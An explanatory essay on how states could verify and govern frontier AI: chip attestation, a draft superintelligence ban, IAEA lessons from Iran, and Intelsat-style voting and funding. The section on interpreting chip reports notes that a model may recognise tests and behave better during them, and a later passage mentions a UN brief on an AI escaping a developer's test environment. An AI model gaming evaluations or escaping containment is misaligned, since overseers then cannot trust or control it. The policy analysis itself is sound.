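Inspectors on site could count the chips and check their serial numbers, but they couldn't tell by looking what the chips had been computing. If they read the programs and data to find out, they might learn secrets worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Several groups of researchers therefore want the chips themselves to produce the evidence, a process called attestation.

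Each chip used for training would hold a secret digital key that its owner could not read. The chip would record how much computation it had done and sign the record with the key, so that inspectors could detect any later change. The record could also include a fingerprint of the model, a short number calculated from the weights that changes if the weights do but doesn't reveal them. Inspectors could then pick a short stretch of the training run at random and have the company repeat it on a guarded machine. If the fingerprints matched, the company had probably described its work truthfully. Inspectors could do this check without seeing the company's code.

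Some AI chips already on sale include a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data private even from the owner of the machine. Cloud customers use it for confidential data. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a more ambitious design in which a chip could also enforce limits on its own use. Researchers have also proposed geofencing, which would stop chips from working outside a permitted area.

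| Method | Status | What inspectors would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sellers and customs offices keep records, but there is no international register | Smuggled chips, and how owners use the registered ones |
| Data-centre declarations | Proposed | Sites that nobody declares |
| On-site inspections | Routine for nuclear facilities; no international body can inspect AI sites | Work done between visits, and what the chips compute |
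| Trusted execution environments | On sale in some chips | Older chips, and whether a protected computation breaks a rule |
| Signed reports of chip use, and geofencing | Research stage | Older chips, and tampering by skilled attackers |

Tampering is probably the most serious weakness. Commercial security features mostly have to keep out hackers, but a government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own laboratories and could spend months extracting a key. Gomes also names old hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties as problems such a system would have to solve.

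Even an honest report could be hard to interpret. Inspectors would want to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one for customers, but when companies improve a model through reinforcement learning, the model produces huge numbers of answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Tests of the finished model also provide weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

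### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed plan to use these methods comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and believe it could cause human extinction if anyone built it before learning to control it. Their agreement, drafted in November 2025, would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

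The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council, with a technical body under the council to coordinate the checks. Scher and colleagues want few governments on the council so that it can change the rules quickly, but they want the coalition to include every country. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

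| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances frontier AI or could defeat the checks | Restricted |

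The ban would set its limit below the amount of computation used to train many models already in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

Intelligence agencies and police would first have to find the world's AI chips, with help from sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers. Owners would then move any large group of chips into a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access there, because the draft does not assume that attestation is ready. With better chips, owners could later have fewer inspections and use their hardware more freely.

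The limit of 16 chips is low enough that many university departments and small companies would have to move their equipment, since 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. But 16 chips could still complete a 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP run in 18 days. If the computation needed for a given performance kept falling tenfold every two years, then four years from now a run of that size could achieve what takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today. Developers could then reach the forbidden level at unmonitored sites.

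Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason. If nobody looked for better training methods, the thresholds would stay useful for longer. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. This is much harder than counting chips, because a few people can develop an important idea at a whiteboard and leave no trace. The restrictions might also cover work that other fields need, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train could do the same for a frontier model.

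Many people will reject the plan because they don't accept its premise. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance below 10%. A government that shares the majority's view would give up new medicines and economic growth to prevent something it considers unlikely. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% risk of extinction is far above what societies accept from nuclear power.

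They also concede that inspections could leak sensitive information, that companies and financial markets would lose money, and that the United States would give up its lead. They accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the current course creates more. Two governments would decide what research the rest of the world could do, and Hatz notes that critics have accused the nuclear regime of creating a similar hierarchy among states.

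Gomes objects to restrictions in general on practical grounds. When people lose legal access to AI without getting a supervised alternative, some turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own computers, and regulators then see less than before. This objection would be weaker against limits on frontier training, which is hard to do on a home computer, than against broad limits on small models, which the draft largely does not restrict.

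Scher and colleagues believe the draft would have worked with the technology of 2025, and they may well be right. They also acknowledged that advances in AI could weaken it and that there was no political will to adopt it. OpenAI's data from 2026 suggest that advances in AI are becoming a bigger problem for the draft.

### Penalties for breaking the rules

Suppose inspectors find 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. If the owner filed a form late, the institution could demand a correction and visit more often. If the owner was hiding a training run, the government should shut down the run and prosecute the owner. The institution would need stronger penalties if the government itself was responsible, perhaps suspension from joint research first and then trade restrictions. Small penalties for small breaches are easier to impose, and states are less likely to leave an agreement over them.

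Scher and colleagues propose punishing violations with economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. A country that can't buy chips will fall behind eventually, but its existing chills will keep working for years. The institution could penalise a country faster if chips limited themselves unless they received regular approval. But whoever controlled the approvals would also have power over the country's banks and hospitals, so few governments would want such chips in their data centres.

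An institution's members could also restrict trade, as in Trager and colleagues' plan, or refer a breach to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA can. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto there, so referral would mainly threaten countries that have neither a veto nor a close ally with one.

States might also act without any institution. Scher and colleagues say the coalition should disrupt the development of superintelligence if other measures fail. Hatz describes a related idea by Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. But a government acting on bad intelligence might attack an ordinary data centre, and even an accurate attack could start a war or end the inspections that provided the warning.

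### How the IAEA lost access in Iran

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows how wide the gap between detecting a violation and enforcing the rules can be. On 12 June 2025, its 35-country Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

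Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* describes this as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Under the IAEA's assumptions, a state could convert uranium in this chemical form in one to three weeks. Inspectors have not checked the uranium since June 2025.

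Inspectors did some work at undamaged sites later in 2025, but stopped again after the United States and Israel launched another attack on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since that attack. The agency wrote that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile". It also didn't know the exact location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants.

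Inspectors sealed about 440 kg of uranium during their last visit, according to UN Geneva (2026), but they need to return to check whether the seals are intact. Meanwhile, the IAEA has studied commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

The IAEA knows that Iran is not giving it the access it is owed, but doesn't know whether Iran has moved the uranium towards a weapon. In its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Iran denies wanting a bomb.

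Iran also denies breaking its agreement. Its foreign ministry spokesperson blamed the American and Israeli attacks for inspectors' loss of access, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a longer war, The Jerusalem Post reports. His example suggests that inspectors can work safely enough during a war, but a government that expects further attacks may also worry that inspectors' reports will help its enemies choose targets. Owners of AI data centres could have the same fear if states adopted a policy of sabotage.

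Governments were slow to act on the Board's finding. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report such a breach to the Security Council, but the Board delayed doing so for 15 months to give Iran time to cooperate. Britain, France, Germany and the United States said in a joint statement (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026) that the IAEA's staff "have done their job" and asked the Board to do the same.

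The Board finally referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that this was the first such referral in 20 years and that China and Russia voted against it. FDD, an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, did not expect either country to support new penalties. In October, both voted against putting the subject on the Security Council's agenda. Permanent members can't veto a procedural vote, so Grossi was able to speak, but they can veto new sanctions.

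In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, diplomats tried to prevent a veto in the UN Security Council from blocking sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Vetoing that resolution would let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, and the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

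The procedure got round the veto, but it could not make every powerful country apply the sanctions, and the inspectors ended up with less access than they had just been promised. Iran said it would suspend an arrangement, made earlier that month, for inspectors to return. A year later Russia and China still opposed reviving the committee that would oversee the sanctions, as The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports.

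An AI agreement would need faster responses. A country that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in about a month, long before a board that took 15 months referred the case. Members could agree in advance to stop chip sales to a country on the day it blocked an inspection. That threat would be serious for a country that imports its chips, but much weaker for the United States or China. If one of those two cheated, the main penalty would be that the other resumed its own training, so each would need to detect a breach early enough to avoid falling far behind.

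## Who would belong, vote and pay?

The IAEA's board took 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council. The founders of an AI institution could write rules that let it act faster, but the same rules would decide which countries could be outvoted. The founders would probably have to live with those rules, because institutions are difficult to change once they exist, as Stix points out in *Foundations for the future* (2021).

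### Membership, inside or outside the UN

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts two ideas of membership. Clubs such as the OECD seek members with shared values, accepting a smaller membership in return for unity. WAICO requires only that members be sovereign states, which many governments may find more attractive.

A small group can usually agree faster. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, began in 1964 so that countries could own and run communications satellites together. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), American officials kept the negotiations out of the UN because they feared Soviet delays. They also wanted votes to depend on each country's use of the system, and expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country. They negotiated with Western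 Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia instead, and reached an agreement two years after Congress authorised the project.

The founders of a small group also set its first priorities, which Stix calls a first-mover advantage. Countries that join later have to accept rules they did not help write. A wider founding group would avoid this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that an international AI project would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region.

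Even when every country has a seat, some have much more influence than others. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that countries' involvement in the UN's work on AI varies with their interests and the size of their diplomatic services. It also describes two rival "Groups of Friends" on AI at the UN. The United States and Morocco lead one, which has about 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead the other, which has about 80.

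Working inside the UN would make it easier to include every country, but would not require equal votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a UN specialised agency, and its richer members have more votes. Whether membership should be small or universal depends more on the institution's job than on whether it is part of the UN. A few countries can run a useful laboratory, but a ban on dangerous training eventually has to cover every country where a developer could build a large data centre.

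### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat's members owned its satellites and voted in proportion to what they paid. Each government could take part itself or name a telephone company to do so. The American member, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), was a private company that Congress had created. It also managed the system.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) initially gave the United States 61% of the votes, though Forethought puts the figure at 60.1%. Britain came next with 8.4%, then France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Existing members' shares shrank as new members joined, but newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 83% of its original size, or about 50.6%.

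The founders had promised to negotiate permanent rules to replace these interim ones. They hoped to finish by 1970, but the new rules, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), did not take effect until February 1973.

| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible vote | United States, 61% at first | 40% for any member of the board |
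| Most important decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 more; for some matters, 8.5 more after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes from at least four board members, or all board members but three |
| Bodies with equal votes | None | An assembly of governments and a meeting of investors |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition |

At first, the United States could settle routine matters alone. On 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, it needed 12.5 more votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the Europeans still refused after 60 days, support from Canada, Australia and Japan could be enough on some of these decisions. None of the 14 could pass without the United States, because the other members had only 39 votes in total.

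The permanent rules weakened this veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but the rest of the board could override it unless three other board members took its side. Governments had equal votes in the assembly, which decided on treaty amendments and made recommendations on general policy. The board, where votes depended on investment, controlled budgets and contracts.

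Each member's investment share depended on how much it used the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries used them more. *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, puts the American share at 19% that year, still the largest among Intelsat's 139 members.

### An Intelsat for advanced AI?

Forethought, a research group, sees Intelsat as a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The United States had the money and technology to launch satellites alone, but it worked with other countries to win over developing nations during the Cold War. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

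The bargain behind Intelsat could suit AI too. The United States got control during the early years, when it cared most about the choice of satellite, and its allies got some influence immediately and a promise of more later. The allies might have more to offer in AI. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories can't currently replace.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty, though it says many of the details are probably wrong. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Members would need the project's permission to train a model elsewhere using more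 than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

Under the proposal, the United States could decide most questions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. But companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted toward the total, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes. It would then need only the founders' support, a requirement the draft treaty text leaves out.

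The promise to share power later is harder to trust with AI than it was with satellites. In 1964, people expected the American lead to shrink, but a country that controlled the first AGI might become so powerful that it had no reason to renegotiate. Forethought's interim rules could last until five years after AGI arrives, so the United States would have most of its extra votes when they mattered most. The proposal tries to limit this danger by giving each founder's leadership a switch to shut down the data centres and splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders.

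Military secrecy is another difficulty. Armed forces built their own satellite systems and left Intelsat to run a mostly civilian service, but the same AI model might both write business software and plan cyberattacks. Forethought suggests starting with close allies, who already share intelligence. That would probably leave out China, at least at first. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat, but its rival system remained small. China is already a leading AI state, so a project without it might become one side of the race.

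*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a less centralised model, in which people around the world would buy shares in AI companies that operate under government rules. It argues that this would be more practical than copying Intelsat or CERN, especially if AGI is close. The model would need no new developer, but buying shares would give a foreign government much less say over safety than a seat on a board with real powers.

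Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes found an institution it could do without. But the United States secured terms that guaranteed it more than half the votes, and it wanted satellite communications to spread.

### One decision under three voting rules

As an illustration, suppose an AI institution has 42 members. The United States has provided 40% of the investment, China 20%, eight middle powers 3% each and 32 smaller countries 0.5% each. The institution requires a model to score at least 90 out of 100 on a safety test before release, and one member proposes raising that threshold to 95.

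Under equal votes, the proposal needs support from two-thirds of the members, or 28 of 42. Under weighted votes, it needs support from members that together account for two-thirds of the investment. Under a two-key rule, it needs the United States, China and a majority of the other 40 members.

| Members in favour | Equal votes | Investment-weighted votes | Two-key rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 8 middle powers, 24 smaller countries | 33 of 42: passes | 56%: fails | No US support: fails |
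| United States, China, 2 middle powers, 4 smaller countries | 8 of 42: fails | 68%: passes | 6 of the other 40: fails |
| United States, China, 5 middle powers, 20 smaller countries | 27 of 42: fails | 85%: passes | 25 of the other 40: passes |

In the first case, equal votes would force a stricter test on the United States, which might leave and withdraw its 40% of the money. In the second, weighted votes would let eight countries bind 34 others, some of which might suspect the leaders of raising the standard to keep out new competitors.

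The two-key rule avoids both problems, but lets either leading state block any decision. Countries could soften it by requiring majorities within groups of countries instead of the consent of two named states. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, no single country can veto a tightening of existing controls, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

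If decisions required consensus, the proposal would fail in all three cases. Intelsat still usually worked by consensus, and members are more likely to follow a decision they have accepted. But GAO later reported that some of Intelsat's owners complained that decisions took too long, and that it was turned into a private company in 2001 partly to speed them up.

Requiring a larger majority also gives small members more influence relative to large ones, but it makes decisions harder to reach. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) calculates each IMF member's voting power from how often its votes could turn a losing side into a winning one. Morocco, with 0.21% of the votes, has 0.19% of this power when half the votes are enough and 0.34% when a decision needs 85%. However, the United States has about 16% of the votes, so it can block an 85% decision alone.

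A veto's effect also depends on what happens when members can't agree. If stricter rules need everyone's approval, one reluctant state can keep a weak test in place. The founders could make it easier to tighten a rule than to relax it, for example by letting a simple majority raise the required test score but requiring both keys to lower it. That would make joining riskier for the leading states.

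### Dues, donations and levies

Most intergovernmental organisations charge their members dues, often based on national income, as CERN does. Dues make the budget predictable as long as the largest members pay. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, only members of the executive council would contribute, at first the United States and China. Other countries would join for free but have no vote on the budget. The inspectors could lose much of their money if either the United States or China stopped paying.

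Intelsat's members were investors who shared the initial cost, estimated at $200 million, and earned a return from the fees that users paid. Gleason (1997), in *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform*, told the US Senate that the structure reflected a need to spread financial risk. If total contributions were going to exceed $300 million, all the investors had to meet first, and none had to pay more than its share of the original estimate. A joint AI developer could sell services and repay its members in a similar way, but a safety inspectorate would have little to sell.

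Voluntary donations could fund an institution sooner, since willing governments don't have to wait for others. But a donor can choose which projects to support, and might stop giving after a report it dislikes.

A levy on developers would make the companies that create the risk pay for checking it. If developers spent $20 billion a year on large training runs, for example, a 1% levy would raise $200 million. National governments would probably have to collect the levy, and could withhold the money during a dispute. The institution would also lose income whenever it stopped companies from training, which would give it a reason not to stop them. Basing the levy on the previous few years' spending would reduce that problem.

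### Companies and the risk of capture

An AI institution will need companies' knowledge, and perhaps their models, but a company with a vote could help write the rules for itself and its rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. Forethought's proposal would let companies invest and share the profits without voting.

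Intelsat gave a company a much larger role: COMSAT both managed the satellites and cast the American votes. But COMSAT could not set its own pay alone, because that was one of the decisions that needed 12.5 votes beyond the American share.

Other conflicts of interest were harder to prevent. Many of Intelsat's owners were national telephone monopolies that also controlled access to their home markets. GAO found that these owners had a financial reason to keep competing satellite companies out, and cited an analysis showing that they charged customers large markups. Competitors had to share business plans with Intelsat to show that they would not do it significant economic harm. COMSAT replied that Intelsat also had duties its rivals lacked, such as serving the whole world at non-discriminatory rates.

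A consultative role seems the best compromise for AI companies. They could comment on draft standards and explain technical problems, but would leave the room before a vote. If they were excluded altogether, they might refuse to share what they know, and the institution could then write a test that doesn't work. Even a consultative role carries some risk of capture, because large companies can afford to send experts to every meeting and small ones can't. Publishing the companies' comments and limiting how soon the institution's staff can take industry jobs would reduce that risk.

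States can also abuse an institution. Suppose an organisation could change the rules built into every AI chip if 70 out of 100 votes were in favour. A country with fewer than 31 votes could not block a change alone. The others might vote to slow down the type of chip it relied on, perhaps to force it to share its technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the same power could restrain a country that was becoming too dominant. Countries might accept the arrangement if they were unsure which side of such a vote they would be on. The United States and China can already guess which side they would be on, so they would probably insist on a veto.

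### Keeping the rules up to date

Each government normally has to ratify changes to a treaty, which can take years. Founders can avoid this by putting the main duties in the treaty and the technical details in annexes that are easier to change. Under ICAO's founding treaty, the organization's council can adopt a new aviation annex by a two-thirds vote, and the annex takes effect unless a majority of member countries object. An AI treaty could require governments to license dangerous training and leave the compute threshold and safety tests to an annex.

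Scher and colleagues would allow even faster changes. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the compute threshold immediately, which would be fast enough to respond to a sudden improvement in training methods. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could block that approval.

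Review dates force governments to reconsider the whole agreement, and a sunset clause ends it unless they renew it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year limit on training computation. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for safely raising the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

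An end date may persuade cautious governments to sign, but a country that wants the limits to end can refuse to extend them. Finke also acknowledges that companies could spend the final months preparing to expand and lobbying against renewal. The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons chose a 25-year term, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely.

Finke would also let a country leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he chose that period to give members time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. He would omit the exit clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. Past exits have caused trouble. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and many governments still do not recognise North Korea's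 2003 withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty.

### What poorer countries would want in return

Poorer countries have few frontier developers to restrict, but an institution may need their votes and their promise not to host developers who want to escape the rules. At the UN and in Shanghai, their governments have asked for access to models and computing power, training, and a say in decisions.

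Forethought's plan would give 10% of the project's shares to countries that followed the rules, with half of them divided equally and half according to population. If the project made a profit of $100 billion and 150 countries with a combined 7 billion people qualified, a country of 50 million people would receive about $33 million from the equal half and $36 million from the population half, or roughly $1.40 per person. Cheap access to the models might be worth more to it than the money. Countries that broke the rules would lose the payments, the access and all AI-related trade.

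Intelsat's experience suggests that a firm rule on prices can help poorer countries a lot. It had to charge every user the same rate for the same service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poorer ones paid less too. Many developing countries opposed breaking up the organisation in the 1990s because they feared losing affordable telephone and data services. An AI institution could adopt the same rule for access to its models.

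Access alone may not satisfy developing countries. Gomes warns that a system of monitored chips could leave them with infrastructure they can use but not govern. Under the Forethought plan, they would get a share of the profits, while the United States and eight other founders, none of them low-income, would hold 67% of the equity.

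## Can existing organisations take on the job?

An existing organisation has already settled who belongs, how members vote and what each one pays. It also has staff and legal standing, so governments could give it work on AI without negotiating a founding treaty. But governments set up today's organisations for other purposes, and none has the powers it would need to oversee frontier developers. Adding those powers could be nearly as hard as creating a new organisation.

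### The case for building on what exists

If governments wanted common tests for AI systems that help fly passenger aircraft, they could go through ICAO, which already has 193 member states, auditors and a procedure for updating technical standards. A new AI organisation would have to hire its own aviation experts and persuade the same governments to join, and airlines might then face two sets of rules. Health and telecommunications agencies could similarly cover AI in their own fields.

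A new organisation also gives governments another place to take a dispute. They can choose whichever body is most likely to give the answer they want, a practice political scientists call forum shopping. A country that lost an argument about technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for instance, could soon raise it again at WAICO.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Klein and Patrick, traces how enthusiasm for a single central body faded. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick concluded that AI raised too many different problems, and involved too many kinds of actor, for one organisation to handle. They expected a regime complex instead, in which governments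 would found some new bodies but more often extend the mandates of existing ones.

Klein and Patrick give three reasons why this arrangement suits AI. Different bodies can work on different problems at once, so poorer countries don't have to wait for a deal on military AI to get better access to civilian models. Governments can also choose members to fit the subject, inviting every country to some talks and only a few capable ones to others. And they can begin with non-binding agreements where a treaty would take too long. Climate policy already works this way, with separate treaties, scientific assessments, funds and coalitions of cities.

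The arrangement also has drawbacks. With nobody in charge, organisations may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Dissatisfied governments can choose whichever forum suits them or set up a rival one. Klein and Patrick consider this particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. They point to cyberspace, where discord among the major powers left governance extremely fragmented. To reduce this risk, they recommend agreeing on shared principles early and including rivals in some of the talks, as Britain did when it invited China to Bletchley Park. China proposed WAICO 16 months after they published this advice.

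Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, go further and recommend strengthening the existing regime complex rather than founding ambitious new bodies. They call the current one weak because its parts mostly work separately. They attribute this partly to rivalry between states, which see AI as a source of economic and military advantage and have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. They also blame the institutions, which have been slow to adapt even though they now have more members and harder problems than their founders expected. A new organisation would not end the rivalry, and they say earlier waves of new bodies arguably made the problem of overlapping mandates worse.

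Existing organisations would need a lot of strengthening to take on the job. Fewer than a quarter of the 193 governments that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had gone on to work with UNESCO on the tools for applying it. Every G20 government supports fairness in AI, but they interpret it differently. European governments have taken it to mean restricting facial recognition, while China permits software that identifies people's ethnicity.

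Better coordination could help with some of this. For example, if the OECD, the ITU and the safety institutes used one definition of a serious incident, a company could file one report instead of three. But coordination can't supply a power that none of the bodies has, so if none of them has inspectors, working together won't let them carry out inspections.

### Mandates, consensus and amendments

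An organisation can act only within its mandate. The IAEA's statute covers atomic energy and ICAO's treaty covers civil aviation, so neither could inspect a company training a general-purpose model. The UN's scientific panel can study frontier AI, but only by reviewing existing research.

According to an argument from July 2026, the UN works on how AI is used and has no presence where companies make it. Much of its work does concern use. The ITU's AI for Good summits promote helpful applications, and the Global Dialogue grew out of a resolution about development. Officials with that focus might hear that an AI system had given patients bad advice, but they would have nobody placed to notice a dangerous model during training.

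The argument is a little too broad, since the UN panel's brief in September 2026 dealt with an escape from a developer's own test environment. It also leaves open what a UN presence in San Francisco would achieve. The UN could easily open an office there, but its staff would learn little unless the companies or the American government let them into the laboratories.

Consensus rules can stop an organisation from using a mandate it already has. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation notes that critics call the UN reactive because it waits for its members to agree before it acts. She thinks AI is an exception, because UN discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013. But those discussions have not produced a treaty. Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide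 by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In November 2026, according to 72news.ru, governments postponed UN discussion of regulating AI-based weapons until 2028.

Governments could widen an organisation's mandate by amending its founding treaty, but that can take decades. In 1980, ICAO's members adopted an amendment letting countries transfer their safety duties for leased aircraft, and it took effect in 1997. The IAEA's members approved a larger Board of Governors in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect. ICAO can revise its technical annexes much faster, but only on subjects its treaty already covers.

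### Money, staff and access to laboratories

The UN would have to take on this work while its budget and staff are shrinking. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* records cuts of 15% in financial resources and nearly 19% in staffing, with 2,900 posts abolished at the start of the year. The American representative welcomed a saving of $570 million for his country and asked the UN to get "back to basics". The United States is therefore unlikely to want a large new inspectorate inside the UN.

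Even the reduced budget depends on members paying what they owe. By the end of 2025, they owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, equal to about 46% of the 2026 budget. The UN must also return unspent money to its members as credits, even if it went unspent because they paid late or not at all. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* reports that Guterres warned the organisation could run out of cash by July 2026. The committee could not agree on a remedy in March and postponed the decision.

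Existing organisations would also struggle to match the pay at AI companies. The UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, for many years the American one, and AI companies offer experienced researchers far more. An organisation that mainly reviews research can manage with volunteers, as the IPCC does, because scientists gain prestige from taking part and keep their jobs. But inspectors need to work full-time and can't also be employees of the companies they inspect. National safety institutes could lend staff, although the organisation would then depend on the governments whose companies it was checking.

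An existing organisation with a wider mandate would still need states' consent to inspect laboratories. The IAEA's inspectors depend on each state's consent, and the agency had to ask again when it wanted to visit more places. If members gave it responsibility for AI, it would have to ask once more, and the consent of the United States and China would matter most. The IAEA has experience of running inspections, which a new organisation would lack, but getting those two countries to agree would be the hardest negotiation for either.

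### Why states create institutions last

In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal explain why governments rarely begin by founding a new institution. They assume that governments lack the time and information to compare every possible design. A government therefore first tries a familiar option that takes little effort, and looks no further if the result is good enough.

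A government starts by using the institution that already deals with the subject. If the results are poor, it turns to another existing one. If none is suitable, it tries to change one. It creates a new institution only as a last resort, because negotiations are expensive and the result is uncertain. Governments have now tried all four options for AI.

| Option | Examples in AI | What is still missing |
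|---|---|---|
| Use | UNESCO's ethics recommendation; ITU standards | Any duty on governments or companies to comply |
| Select | The G7 for a code of conduct; the Council of Europe for a treaty | China, which takes part in neither |
| Change | The General Assembly's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Power to test, inspect or set rules |
| Create | The network of safety institutes; WAICO | A right to examine developers' models |

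Governments have not followed the expected order, in which they create a new institution only as a last resort. Fifteen countries founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, before most existing organisations had done much about the technology. China proposed WAICO a month before the General Assembly agreed terms for its panel and Dialogue. Creating an institution was apparently not a last resort in these cases, probably because the founders gave up so little. The theory behind the expected order fits better if it counts the freedom that members lose as well as the trouble of negotiating. By that measure, governments have not yet tried the hardest option, which is to create an institution that would take away much of their freedom.

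Governments can also disagree about whether existing organisations are good enough. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. That may satisfy a leading AI state that wants to hear other countries' views and keep its freedom of action. A country that fears an accident in another country's laboratory has more reason to want a stronger institution, but it usually can't build one without the leading states.

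The theory also implies that governments that sincerely wanted a strong AI institution might still spend several years trying easier options first. The slow progress since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that incumbents are resisting one. The evidence would be stronger if a leading state agreed that existing bodies had failed and still refused to change them or build another.

### What international officials want

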